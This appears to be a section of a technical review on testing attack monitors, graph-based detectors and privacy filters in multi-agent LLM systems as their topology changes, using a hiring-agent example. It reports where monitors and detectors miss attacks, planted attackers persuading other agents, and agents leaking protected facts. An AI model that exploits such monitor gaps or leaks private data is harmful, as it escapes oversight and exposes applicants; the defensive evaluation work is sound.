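Monitoring every link still covers every message when the topology changes, but it is slow and expensive. In some of ORBIT's job-sharing runs, the monitor took so long that the agents got only about 40% of their turns before time ran out, and Hagag and colleagues excluded those runs. A monitored set of 50 coding tasks cost about $41, or 82 cents per task. That figure includes the cost of the agents' own work, so it doesn't show how much the monitor added.

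Monitoring only the final action takes few resources and depends little on how the agents are connected, but it can't undo an earlier disclosure and may miss a recommendation based on a false reference. Adding a check to every tool that can cause harm covers more cases without monitoring the whole conversation.

Two 2026 studies looked at monitoring only some positions. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) ranks links by how much damage a corrupted message on each would probably do. Six of its eight measures come from the graph, such as how many shortest routes use a link and whether there is another route around it. The other two come from clean test runs and measure how much accuracy falls when a link is removed or its messages are replaced with filler. The ranking uses no data from attacks.

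They tested the method on eight topologies, five models and three kinds of work. On average, the most damaging 20% of links accounted for more than half of the successful attacks. In customer service, monitoring the top-ranked 10% of links covered 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for links chosen at random.

A monitor can be on a link that an attack passes through and still fail to stop the attack. With a real detector on a fifth of the links, choosing links by the ranking prevented 32.2% of attacks, compared with 14.0% for random placement, so about two thirds still succeeded even with the ranking. Accuracy on clean tasks was 93.3% with the ranking and 97.4% with random placement, perhaps because false alarms do more damage on important links.

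Li and colleagues calculate the ranking separately for each system, so an employer would have to recalculate it after connecting the agents differently. They count an attack as successful when it turns a correct result into a wrong one. A link that matters little to the hiring decision might still carry the most sensitive information, and an employer using this ranking could leave it unmonitored.

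In *AgentSoV*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose which steps to observe to trace a fault to its source. Their method favours steps whose outputs provide information that the other chosen steps don't. In a system run by a central orchestrator, observing 10% of the steps worked as well as observing all of them. A chain of tool calls required observing a larger share of the steps.

This fits the idea that a hub concentrates information, but the two systems also did different tasks. The method also traced faults rather than detecting attacks, and even with full observation it found the exact faulty step only about 39% of the time in the orchestrated system. In a third system, hiding the outputs of either of two agents improved the results, so adding observations can make a monitor less accurate.

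Neither study tests the same attack monitor at the hub, on the links and at the final action. An evaluator can do much of that comparison without rerunning the agents for each position. The evaluator saves complete logs from clean and attacked runs in every topology, then, for each position, gives the monitor only the text available there and records its scores. ORBIT already saves every score, so an evaluator can change the threshold afterwards without running the monitor again.

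Replaying logs doesn't show how agents respond to a block. ORBIT's agents usually found another way to finish harmless work, and a compromised agent might also try again. The evaluator should therefore run the best two or three positions live, with blocking switched on, before choosing one.

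## Testing detectors trained on communication graphs

Unlike a monitor that checks single messages, a detector trained on communication graphs also takes the pattern of links between agents as input. Rewiring the agents therefore changes its input even if every message stays the same. Whether the detector still works depends on whether it has learned how harm spreads in general or only in its training graphs.

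### From messages to a risk score

FGLGuard, Yu and colleagues' detector, is typical. Its main purpose is to let organisations train a detector together without sharing private conversations. Each organisation trains on its own runs and shares only the resulting model parameters.

A small model called a sentence encoder first converts each message into a list of 384 numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then builds a graph of the last three rounds, in which each agent is assigned the average of its messages' lists and each link is assigned further numbers from the conversation. A graph neural network updates each agent's numbers by mixing in those of the agents that send it messages, and it learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each sender. FGLGuard makes two such updates, then converts each agent's numbers into a risk score between 0 and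 1.

A simplified example shows how the connections between agents can affect the score. Suppose each hiring agent has a single number, 0.9 for a references agent that is pushing a false claim and 0.1 for the others. In one update, each agent's new number is half its old number plus half the average of its senders' numbers. An agent with no senders keeps its number.

| Agent | Before | After, in the chain | After, fully connected |
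|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Skills | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| References | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Compliance | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Hiring | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A threshold of 0.4 flags only the references agent in the fully connected system. In the chain, it also flags the compliance agent, which has only received the false claim. A real network can learn to avoid this mistake, but it does so from the graphs in its training data.

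The number of updates also limits which agents' messages can affect a score. With two updates, the hiring agent's score in the chain can draw on messages from the compliance and references agents, but not from the intake agent, which is four links away. When the hiring agent is the hub of a star, its score can draw on messages from every other agent, because each of those agents is one link away.

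### G-Safeguard in four topologies

In February 2025, Wang and colleagues published G-Safeguard, a detector trained on conversations among GPT-4o-mini agents, some of which had instructions to mislead the others. The training graphs had densities from 0.2 to 1, where 1 is fully connected. The researchers tested the detector in chains, trees, stars and random graphs, with five models and three kinds of attack.

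Their attack success rate is the share of agents that give a malicious or incorrect response, so it includes ordinary mistakes. The table shows this rate for GPT-4o-mini on commonsense questions, where attackers argued for a wrong answer.

| Topology | Before discussion | After three rounds, no detector | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 29.1% | 45.9% | 27.5% |
| Tree | 29.1% | 45.3% | 31.9% |
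| Star | 29.1% | 48.8% | 29.1% |
| Random | 28.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |

G-Safeguard kept the rate close to its starting level in all four topologies, so the wiring made little difference here.

The results for attacks through tools were less consistent. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attack success rate was 3 to 8 percentage points higher with G-Safeguard than without it in every topology, which suggests that the problem was the model or the attack rather than the topology. With DeepSeek-V3, the topology seemed to matter. G-Safeguard cut the rate from 67.9% to 25.0% in the star and from 50.0% to 26.7% in the random graphs. It did not lower the rate in the chain, and the rate rose slightly in the tree, so an evaluator who tested DeepSeek only in the star would have missed these failures.

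Wang and colleagues conclude that G-Safeguard transfers easily to unseen topologies. Their tests support this for a detector trained on graphs of many densities. They did not train a detector on one topology and test it on another, so the results don't show how well a detector trained only on chains would perform on other topologies.

Without retraining, a detector trained on teams of eight agents reduced the attack success rate from 50.8% to 11.5% in a team of 65 and from 22.8% to 2.2% in a team of 80.

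These rates depend on both the detector and what the system does after the detector flags an agent. If G-Safeguard correctly flags the references agent in the hiring chain and cuts its outgoing links, the compliance and hiring agents also stop receiving the work of the intake and skills agents. In the fully connected system, the intake and skills agents can still reach the hiring agent directly. An evaluator should therefore record which agents the detector flags, separately from what happens after the system cuts their links.

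### Training in one topology and testing in another

Yu and colleagues tested topology transfer directly in September 2026. Teams of four agents running gpt-5-nano attempted the same 2,000 Agent-SafetyBench tasks in each of four topologies, and a separate model judged whether each run was safe. The researchers trained one detector per topology and tested each detector on 400 held-out tasks in every topology. The table gives the AUROC.

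| Trained on | Tested on random | Tested on chain | Tested on tree | Tested on star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.704 | 0.849 | 0.804 | 0.840 |
| Chain | 0.559 | 0.874 | 0.848 | 0.865 |
| Tree | 0.596 | 0.847 | 0.860 | 0.861 |
| Star | 0.569 | 0.874 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| Synthetic tool attacks | 0.512 | 0.524 | 0.522 | 0.557 |

Comparing scores within a column is fairer because they come from the same test runs. In each column, the matched detector is the one trained on the topology being tested. In the chain, tree and star columns, detectors trained on another of these three topologies scored at most 0.03 below the matched detector, and detectors trained on random graphs scored 0.03 to 0.06 below it. The gap was much larger in the random column, where detectors trained on chains, trees or stars scored 0.11 to 0.15 below the matched detector.

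Comparing scores along a row overstates the loss from training on the wrong topology. The detector trained on chains scored 0.874 on chains and 0.559 on random graphs, a drop of 0.315. But the detector trained on random graphs scored only 0.704 on them, so about 0.170 of the drop comes from the random graphs being harder, and the other 0.145 comes from training on the wrong topology. Similarly, the detector trained on random graphs did better on chains than on random graphs because the chains were easier.

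The random graphs may have been hard because they contained only about a fifth of the possible links. With four agents, that is an average of 2.4 links, fewer than the three in a chain. If each link is drawn independently, the agent that gives the final answer receives no messages in 51% of these graphs, which leaves the detector little evidence from other agents when it scores that answer.

This could also explain why transfer worked better in one direction. Random graphs include both isolated and connected agents for a detector to train on, while chains, trees and stars include few or no isolated agents.

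Results for other team sizes offer some support. Yu and colleagues reran the tasks in random graphs with three to eight agents and retrained the detector for each size. The middle column is calculated assuming that links are independent.

| Agents | Chance that the final agent receives no messages | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64% | 0.550 |
| 4 | 51% | 0.726 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.693 |
| 6 | 33% | 0.775 |
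| 7 | 26% | 0.770 |
| 8 | 21% | 0.784 |

Detection mostly improved as agents became less likely to be isolated, although larger teams also produce more text for the detector to use. Testing random graphs in which every agent has a route to the final decision would show whether isolation or irregular wiring causes the problem.

The good transfer between chains, trees and stars came from a fairly mild test, because these topologies are similar when there are only four agents. In a team of 20, a message might cross 19 links in a chain but no more than two in a star. A detector that transfers between small versions of these topologies may not transfer between large ones.

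### Changed content or changed wiring

Yu and colleagues conclude that the remaining barrier to transfer is "content shift, not graph shape". Their main evidence comes from a G-Safeguard detector trained by its official recipe on synthetic tool attacks. It scored 0.999 on that kind of data but 0.51, close to guessing, on the new tasks. The same design reached about 0.70 after retraining on the new tasks.

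Other results show that content matters. Detectors averaged only 0.54 to 0.57 on kinds of tasks they hadn't been trained on. When the researchers replaced gpt-5-nano with Qwen3-8B as the model running the agents, FGLGuard's AUROC fell from 0.726 to 0.637, even though they repeated the whole procedure with the new model.

The matrix supports their conclusion for chains, trees and stars, where the matched detectors scored 0.32 to 0.35 higher than the detector trained on synthetic attacks, and training on the wrong topology lowered the score by at most 0.06. The claim "not graph shape" is too strong for random graphs, where the matched detector gained only 0.19 and training on a chain, tree or star would have removed more than half of that gain.

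The retraining comparison changed the team setup as well as the content. The synthetic attacks came from teams of eight agents with a planted attacker, whereas the new runs came from teams of four with none. Some of the improvement could therefore come from training on the right team size or kind of harm.

The two explanations are hard to separate because rewiring the agents also changes what they write. An agent at the end of a chain comments on its predecessor's answer, while an isolated agent writes only about the task. Yu and colleagues reran the tasks in each topology, so the messages and the links changed together.

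An evaluator could separate them by having the detector score the same messages from stored runs with their real links, with the links of another topology and with no links. Any difference in its scores would come from the graph alone. The evaluator could also train a simple classifier on the messages without the links. If the classifier performs as well as the graph detector, the links add little.

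The matrix is also limited because it comes from one random seed. Over five seeds, FGLGuard averaged 0.726 on random graphs, compared with 0.704 in the matrix, so gaps of 0.02 between the other topologies mean little. The losses of 0.11 or more on random graphs are less likely to be due to chance.

The labels are uncertain too. When GPT-5 relabelled a sample of runs from the guarded systems, its agreement with the original judge was only 0.38 to 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In training, every agent in an unsafe run was also labelled "unsafe". The matrix therefore shows how well a detector recognises an unsafe run, but not whether it can identify the agent responsible, which is necessary if the system responds by cutting that agent's links.

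### Detectors that look for the odd one out

G-Safeguard and FGLGuard need labelled examples of unsafe behaviour. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) doesn't, because it trains only on normal conversations. It imitates attacks by adding random noise to the numbers that represent some of the agents, and the network learns to place normal agents close together and altered ones further away. After training, BlindGuard gives an agent a high risk score if its average difference from the other agents is large.

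Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a similar idea in XG-Guard, a detector presented in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*. It averages all the agents' messages to estimate the theme of the conversation, then scores each agent by its distance from that theme. It does this for individual words as well as whole messages, so it can show which words contributed to an alarm. It assumes that most agents are benign.

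Both papers report good results across several topologies, but Yu and colleagues found that the two detectors did no better than guessing on Agent-SafetyBench. The last column shows the detectors' AUROC on a different test, in which the researchers planted attackers among agents answering commonsense questions.

| Detector | Random | Chain | Tree | Star | Planted attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
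| BlindGuard | 0.456 | 0.474 | 0.488 | 0.517 | 0.788 |
| XG-Guard | 0.485 | 0.439 | 0.464 | 0.519 | 0.880 |

The detectors failed in all four topologies, so topology can't explain these failures. Yu and colleagues suggest that agents in an unsafe run drift together, so none of them stands out. In the hiring system, all five agents might come to accept a rule that rejects older applicants. If only the compliance agent objected, it would stand out, and the detector might flag it instead of the others.

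The comparison is somewhat unfair to BlindGuard and XG-Guard, which were designed to find a few compromised agents among honest ones and did much better at that task. An evaluator who changed the topology and the kind of harm at the same time could easily blame the topology for a failure caused by the new kind of harm.

### How SAIGuard and INFA-Guard varied topology

In *SAIGuard*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors against planted attacks and altered messages in teams of eight agents. Some of these researchers had also worked on BlindGuard.

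Their own detector, SAIGuard, checks a message before the recipient acts on it. It simulates how the message would affect the agents as it spread through the graph, and a second network reconstructs the result. This network was trained only on normal runs, so it reconstructs unusual results poorly, and a large error raises an alarm. The system can then block the message or ask the sender to rewrite it.

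The table gives the average attack success rate over four kinds of attack. The random-graph figures for G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard are calculated from the reported averages.

| Detector | Chain | Tree | Star | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6% | 33.4% | 36.2% | 33.3% |
| G-Safeguard | 15.4% | 18.6% | 17.1% | 18.3% |
| BlindGuard | 18.9% | 18.9% | 21.0% | 22.4% |
| XG-Guard | 16.9% | 16.6% | 17.1% | 15.5% |
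| SAIGuard | 5.1% | 5.2% | 4.6% | 6.6% |

Each detector's results differed by less than 4 points across the topologies. This is good evidence that wiring mattered little for these attacks, although Shi and colleagues don't report training on some topologies and testing on others.

Their random graphs also had about half of the possible links, so an agent had less than a 1% chance of receiving no messages. That may be why random graphs weren't unusually hard in this test. Evaluators should report a random graph's density and its number of isolated agents, because readers can't tell much about how the agents are connected from the word "random" alone.

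SAIGuard's lead may come partly from how it responds when it detects a compromised agent. It replaces the malicious prompt with a benign one, while the other three detectors isolate the agent. When Shi and colleagues removed SAIGuard's simulation of spreading messages, its F1 score on attacks that poison an agent's memory fell only from 98.7% to 96.0%. Most of its detection therefore didn't depend on the simulation, which fits the view that content matters more than graph shape.

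*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports its main results on random graphs and combines its results for the chain, tree and star into a mean and standard deviation. INFA-Guard's mean attack success rate on those three was more than 3 points below those of the rival methods, and the researchers conclude that it has not overfitted to particular topologies. They describe no test on a topology held out of training. The averages also don't show which topology was worst, so an employer that uses a tree can't tell how well the method works on one.

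INFA-Guard distinguishes attackers from infected agents, which are honest agents that an attacker has persuaded. This distinction is useful because infected agents can keep spreading a false claim after the system has dealt with the attacker. INFA-Guard replaces attackers with copies of benign agents and has a language model rewrite the infected agents' messages.

The detector also relies on the rule that an infected agent should have an attacker or another infected agent as a neighbour. INFA-Guard relabels an apparently infected agent as benign if it has no suspicious neighbours, is more than two links from any known attacker, and shows no noticeable rise in its infection score.

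This rule can remove false alarms, but it needs an accurate graph. In the hiring chain, a compromised intake agent might leave a false note in an applicant file that the hiring agent reads. The declared graph puts these two agents four links apart, so INFA-Guard could wrongly clear the hiring agent. The evaluator should build the detector's graph from logs, then delete a real link from it to measure how much an incomplete record weakens detection.

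### Training graphs, held-out topologies and thresholds

An employer that expects to rewire its agents should train the detector on varied graphs. In the matrix, the detector trained on random graphs lost much less performance on the other topologies than detectors trained on those topologies lost on random graphs. For the hiring system, the training runs could include chains, stars, fully connected graphs and random graphs of several densities. Some of the graphs should contain isolated agents if the hiring agent sometimes skips a specialist. If the employer knows which topology it will use, the training data should include it too.

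To test whether a detector transfers to new topologies, the evaluator should hold out one topology at a time. For example, the evaluator can train one detector on every topology except trees and test it on trees, then train another on every topology except stars and test it on stars. If the evaluator splits all the runs at random instead, every topology will appear in both the training and test data, and the test will measure only how well the detector handles topologies it was trained on.

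The training and test sets also need different tasks. If the same application appears in training as a chain run and in testing as a star run, the detector may recognise the applicant's details. Yu and colleagues kept all runs of each task in the same set.

Like a monitor, the detector needs a separate threshold for each new topology. In one live test by Yu and colleagues, a detector trained on other kinds of tasks ended up with a threshold of 1 and never raised an alarm. BlindGuard instead blocked 12% to 30% of harmless work with a threshold meant to block 5%.

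The evaluator can set the new threshold from clean runs, as for a monitor. The limit on false alarms is certain to hold only for those runs, so the evaluator should also check the threshold on other clean runs. When Yu and colleagues recalibrated FGLGuard with a 5% limit, it blocked 0% to 5% of harmless work on six held-out sets of tasks.

A new threshold isn't always enough. The detector trained on chains has an AUROC of 0.559 on random graphs, so at any threshold it would miss most unsafe runs or raise many false alarms, and it would need retraining. FGLGuard trains in a few minutes on an ordinary processor, so most of the work is collecting and labelling enough runs from the new topology.

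## Testing privacy filters when messages reach new agents

A privacy leak can happen even when every agent is honest. Suppose an applicant asks the compliance agent for a break during the interview because of a heart condition, which that agent is allowed to know about. The employer then adds a scheduling agent, and the compliance agent forwards it the whole case, including the diagnosis. The scheduling agent needs to know about the break but is not allowed to know the diagnosis.

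*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) reports a case in which a scheduling agent gave the user a clean appointment confirmation but sent another agent the patient's complete medical record. In 41.7% of all the paper's runs with two-agent systems, the final answer was clean but messages or shared memory exposed protected information. An evaluator therefore has to read the internal messages and check who receives them.

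### Leakage anywhere and leakage to new agents

Ogundoyin and Ikram took 485 of the *AgentLeak* scenarios, from business, finance, healthcare and law, and tracked one protected fact in each. They ran every scenario in six configurations and searched seven channels for the fact. Two agents came from the original scenario, and the topology added any others, which were not authorized to receive the fact.

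The share of scenarios with an unauthorised disclosure in at least one channel stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%. The share in which the fact reached an added agent varied far more. The table gives the results without an attacker.

| Configuration | Agents | Fact reached an added agent |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0% |
| Star | 7 | 35.3% |
| Fully connected | 4 | 45.6% |
| Fully connected | 7 | 44.1% |
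| Fully connected | 10 | 44.7% |
| Hierarchy | 7 | 49.9% |

The highest rate was 52.2%, in the hierarchy under the strongest attack, so attackers added little.

The first measure can miss this change. Suppose the compliance agent writes the diagnosis into an unprotected log for 60 of 100 applicants. After the employer adds the scheduling agent, the compliance agent still logs the same 60 diagnoses, but also sends 50 of them to the scheduling agent. A test that measures only whether the diagnosis leaked anywhere gives 60% both times.

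The figure for two agents is zero because that system has no added agents, not because it is private. Ogundoyin and Ikram report that even with two agents, the fact reached some unauthorised recipient in 84.3% of scenarios. That is hard to reconcile with the 60.6% to 62.8% for leakage anywhere, which by their definitions should include all such cases. It is therefore safer to compare topologies on a single measure than to compare one measure with another.

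The number of agents made little difference among the fully connected systems. Structure mattered in this setup, since the hierarchy's rate was about 15 percentage points higher than the star's when each had seven agents.

The disclosure rate also depended on the kind of turn. Turns in which one agent asked another to confirm a particular value disclosed the protected fact 25.9% of the time, while no other kind exceeded 2.7%. A test without such questions could make any topology look safer than it is.

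### A filter that checks the recipient

Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter works in three steps:

1. **Detect.** Pattern matching and text classifiers look for values such as account numbers and names. A language model looks for sensitive facts expressed in ordinary prose.
2. **Decide.** The filter looks up whether this recipient may have this value. If so, the value passes unchanged.
3. **Transform.** Otherwise, the filter encrypts an account number into another number of the same format, replaces a name with a consistent pseudonym, or rewrites sensitive prose. If none of these works, it deletes the value.

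The compliance agent would receive the diagnosis, while the scheduling agent might read only that the applicant needs a break. Rewriting messages can be difficult. When the filter changed "pending harassment lawsuit" to "pending legal matter", its own language model still classified the new version as a disclosure.

The main test used 405 scenarios that were not used to develop the filter. Blanket redaction removes every sensitive value it detects, and Presidio is an open-source tool that removes fixed types of personal information.

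| Filter | Unauthorised disclosures remaining | Authorised disclosures kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | |
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| Recipient-based filter | 29.25% | 94.1% |
| Same filter, ignoring the recipient | 29.81% | 100% |

The paper lists 0% as the share of authorised disclosures kept when no filter was used. This figure is probably an error or a placeholder, since nothing would have blocked them.

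The recipient-based filter allows about as much leakage as blanket redaction but blocks far fewer legitimate messages. Most of this advantage comes from having a list of permitted facts at all, as the last row shows, where the filter applies the same list to every recipient. Checking the recipient as well reduced leakage by only another 0.56 points and blocked 5.9% of the authorised disclosures.

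The recipient check had little opportunity to help in these scenarios, which contained 34,581 disclosures that the filter should have blocked and only 303 that it should have allowed. The difference from blanket redaction came from 10 scenarios. Ogundoyin and Ikram warn against treating 94.1% as a precise estimate. The recipient check could matter much more in the hiring system, where one agent may often be allowed to have a fact that another is not.

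Detection was the filter's main weakness, since 95.5% of the 10,116 unauthorised disclosures that remained involved values it had never detected. Facts that depend on context, such as legal strategies and diagnoses like the applicant's heart condition, got through 55.7% of the time, compared with 23.3% for values with a fixed format and 17.6% for values such as names and addresses.

### The filter's results in each topology

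The language model in the detection step scores each passage, and a score of 0.5 or higher counts as a disclosure. Ogundoyin and Ikram chose this threshold using 299 labelled passages from two-agent systems, only 32 of which contained a leak. They report detection accuracy by type of value and by channel, but not by topology.

In early tests, the pattern and text classifiers caught 85.3% of fixed-format values in messages between agents, but only 40.5% in writes to memory and 39.2% in tool calls. If an employer has the agents communicate through a shared file instead, the filter could miss more of the same information.

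The filter's results do appear by topology for disclosures to added agents. The percentages show how many of these disclosures got through.

| Topology | No filter | Recipient-based filter | Blanket redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, 7 agents | 98.0% | 25.9% | 26.7% |
| Fully connected, 4 | 97.9% | 26.9% | 27.0% |
| Fully connected, 7 | 98.0% | 25.1% | 25.5% |
| Fully connected, 10 | 97.6% | 25.4% | 25.9% |
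| Hierarchy, 7 | 97.8% | 26.5% | 26.5% |

The recipient-based filter reduced disclosure by 71 to 73 points in every topology, and blanket redaction was just as consistent. This is good evidence that both filters transfer between these topologies, even though the threshold came from two-agent data.

These percentages count individual disclosures, whereas the earlier ones count scenarios. Even if a filter stops the same share of disclosures in every topology, the risk can differ, because more disclosures get through where more information travels to the wrong agents.

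The same language model helped both to filter the messages and to judge the results, so a paraphrase that it failed to recognise could go undetected at both steps. Information that passes through more agents may be paraphrased more often, so an evaluator should have people label a sample of messages from each topology. The evaluator should also check authorised disclosures, which the paper does not report by topology.

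A stricter rule could use the topology to block any fact whose recipient has a route to an unauthorised agent. When Ogundoyin and Ikram tried this rule, it blocked 14 of 17 authorised disclosures. In a fully connected system, it would stop the compliance agent from receiving the diagnosis, because that agent can message every other agent. The researchers left the rule out of the filter and suggest acting on evidence of actual forwarding instead.

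### Other models and frameworks

Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the main topology comparison with one model, Qwen3-32B, in the LangGraph framework. When they repeated it with other models, facts still reached added agents in every larger system, but the rates and rankings changed.

| Model | Range across the five larger systems |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 57.1% to 65.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% to 49.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4% to 23.5% |
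| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.3% to 11.5% |

Qwen3-32B was the only model that leaked more in the hierarchy than in any other arrangement. Gemini leaked little on average but had a serious weakness in protecting criminal history. In the hierarchy, it never passed on identity numbers or salaries, but it disclosed criminal history in 63.6% of the runs where that was the protected fact.

Changing the framework also changed the ranking. In LangGraph, the hierarchy had the highest rate, at 49.9%. In AutoGen, with the same model, the hierarchy's rate was 24.7%, and the fully connected systems were worse, at up to 37.5%.

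Based on the logs, the reason may be how each framework passes facts between agents. An agent in AutoGen has to repeat a fact in a new message for it to travel further, whereas LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can read without an intermediary repeating the fact. In the hierarchy, AutoGen's disclosure rate was 34.0% in runs where at least one added agent was directly linked to the agent that first had the fact, and 2.8% in runs where the fact had to pass through an intermediary. LangGraph's rates were 55.9% and 60.3%. Ogundoyin and Ikram add that differences in scheduling and control may also contribute.

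### The 150-fold difference between frameworks

In a separate experiment, Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the same scenarios, model and prompts in eight frameworks. AutoGen had the highest leak rate, at 43.4%, followed by LangChain (25.5%), LangGraph (23.7%) and CrewAI (21.0%). Semantic Kernel, LlamaIndex, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's ADK all had rates below 0.7%. AutoGen's rate was about 150 times ADK's 0.29%.

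The division into two groups is more reliable than the ratio. When the researchers repeated the experiment with more randomness in the model's wording, the two groups stayed the same, but ADK's rate rose to 0.40% and the ratio fell to about 108.

The experiment ruled out some explanations for the spread, including random variation and differences in how many disclosures were authorised, but it did not isolate the cause. The two groups also remained when the researchers counted only exact copies of the protected value, so made-up values can't explain the division.

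The difference between messages and shared state doesn't explain it either. That difference would make LangGraph leak more than AutoGen, but AutoGen leaked nearly twice as much in this experiment.

One possible cause is that the connections between agents weren't actually the same across frameworks. Each framework coordinated agents in its own way, such as through handoffs, workflows or a group chat, so the messages may have followed different routes. Leakage was also highest in tool inputs and outputs, which frameworks may handle differently.

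The way leaks were counted could also contribute to the differences between frameworks. The overall rate was 21.4%, but the unweighted average of the eight frameworks' rates is 14.4%. This suggests that each rate is a share of logged events and that the frameworks with higher rates logged more events. If so, two frameworks that behaved alike could get different rates because they log different kinds of events.

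Other evidence suggests that these frameworks do not always keep leak rates low. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents on office tasks with newer models. Grok 4.6 leaked protected information in 88.1% of tasks in OpenAI's Agents SDK and 87.3% in ADK, two of the frameworks with almost no leaks in the earlier experiment. Changing the framework shifted any one model's leak rate by at most 11 percentage points. That was for Claude Opus 5, which leaked in 32.5% of tasks in Claude Code and 43.6% in OpenClaw. These rates are high partly because the researchers kept only tasks on which a trial agent had leaked.

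El Yagoubi and colleagues found similar leak rates across four frameworks, from 28% to 35% of runs. The two studies' results don't conflict, because only CrewAI and LangChain appear in both, and both belong to the leakier group in the later study. An employer who changes frameworks should repeat the privacy test even if the declared topology stays the same, especially since the guardrails may also run at different points.

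### Distance from an agent with private information

*Topology Matters*, first posted in December 2025, studied a deliberate attempt to extract information. One agent, the target, had a document of personal details. Another, the attacker, was instructed to collect as much information as possible while acting as a helpful colleague. After up to ten rounds, the researchers measured the share of the details the attacker had recovered. The table gives the results for six agents with two-way links, averaged over different positions for the attacker and the target.

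| Topology | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 25.3% | 4.3% |
| Star with outer ring | 23.6% | 3.2% |
| Star | 23.2% | 4.1% |
| Ring | 17.0% | 3.7% |
| Tree | 15.1% | 5.3% |
| Chain | 13.0% | 4.1% |

For Llama, systems with more direct routes leaked more. The tree had the highest leak rate for GPT-4o-mini, but the differences were too small to rank the systems.

The distance between the attacker and the target explains much of the Llama result. When the first agent in the chain had the document, its neighbour recovered 21.8% of the details. The rate fell to 13.5% two links away, 6.4% three links away and 1.3% at the far end. But the average for all neighbouring pairs in the chain was 25.0%, almost the same as in the fully connected system, where every pair is adjacent. A chain therefore offers little protection if the attacker is next to the agent with the private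 information.

Most of the leakage occurred in the first two or three rounds, so a short test would catch most of it. The study did not test a privacy filter.

Each agent in this study saw only its neighbours' latest responses, so agents had to repeat information for it to travel further, much as in AutoGen. The LangGraph results suggest that distance between agents may protect information much less when they share state. An employer who separates two agents to protect private information should check that they don't share memory.

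### Rules that follow labelled data

Information-flow control labels data at its source, passes the label on to anything derived from that data, and enforces rules about what labelled agents may do. A paraphrased diagnosis would still carry the label from the medical record, so the system does not need to recognise sensitive text in every message.

However, labels spread too far. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that when a language model combines several inputs, the system currently has to assume that the output contains information from all of them. If an agent has read a medical record, even a harmless sentence it writes therefore gets the record's label.

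Suppose the intake agent reads a medical record labelled "sensitive" and has to send one fact from it to the compliance agent. The links are two-way, the message takes the shortest route, and every agent that handles it gets the label.

| Topology | Route | Agents labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Intake, compliance | 2 |
| Star | Intake, hiring, compliance | 3 |
| Ring | Intake, hiring, compliance | 3 |
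| Chain | Intake, skills, references, compliance | 4 |

If labelled agents are not allowed to send letters, the hiring agent can still write to the applicant in the fully connected system, but not in the star or the ring. In the star, the hiring agent also passes the label to every specialist it messages afterwards. Once the compliance agent reports back, the hiring agent gets the label in every topology.

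In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this process without language models. Five agents carried out tasks of 20 tool calls, some of which introduced sensitive data. The researchers measured utility loss as the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under a sensitive label, because rules might block those calls. They used the number of links that needed monitoring as a rough measure of the security burden.

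The last column shows the utility loss beyond that of an ideal topology, which has exactly the direct links each task needs. These losses are for the case where four of the 20 calls were sensitive. The link counts follow from the paper's definitions, in which the star has one extra agent and the hierarchy has three.

| Topology | Links, 5 agents with tools | Links, 20 agents with tools | Extra utility loss, 5 agents |
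|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh (every pair linked) | 10 | 190 | 0 points |
| Ring | 5 | 20 | About 3 points |
| Hierarchy | 7 | 22 | About 4 points |
| Star | 5 | 20 | About 5 points |

Across nine topologies, the rank correlation between density and utility loss was −0.96, so denser systems tended to lose less utility. This follows largely from the model's assumptions, since extra links save agents from relaying data they don't need. The correlation doesn't show that dense systems are more private. *Topology Matters* recommends sparse connections because they slow down an attacker, whereas Gregory and colleagues measured how often the rules would interfere with work.

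Gregory and colleagues suggest that a sparser random network can perform almost as well as a mesh, and give an example that would need 70% fewer links on average. But the network they tested had a density of 0.7, or seven of the ten possible links, so it used only 30% fewer links than a mesh.

Assigning the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced utility loss in every topology. In the hiring system, this would mean letting only the compliance agent open medical records. Even the ideal topology lost some utility, because the simulation had no way to remove a label.

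Removing a label in a controlled way is called declassification. It would let the compliance agent tell the scheduling agent that the applicant needs a break without passing on the restrictions that apply to the diagnosis. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) chooses the least revealing message that is sufficient for the task from options the developer defines. It attaches conditions to the message, including who may receive it, whether the recipient may forward it and when it expires. Software enforces these conditions each time an agent tries to use the message.

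They compared their system with a filter that only shortens messages, using the same text for both. The filter allowed unauthorised forwarding, while their system blocked it. The system directly addresses the danger that an authorised agent will pass information on, but only if every message, tool call and memory access goes through the enforcing software.

### A privacy test for the hiring system

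The evaluator can start by listing which agents are allowed to have each sensitive fact, including facts that only some agents are allowed to have. Each test application should contain several such facts, some in fixed formats and some in ordinary prose. This tests the recipient check more thoroughly than the 10 scenarios in Ogundoyin and Ikram's test.

To separate the effect of rewiring from the effect of adding an agent, the evaluator can first connect the original five agents differently, then add the scheduling agent, and run each version with the filter on and off. The log should record each disclosed fact, along with its channel, sender and recipient. If the recipient isn't recorded, as with many tool calls, the evaluator should trace which agent reads the result next.

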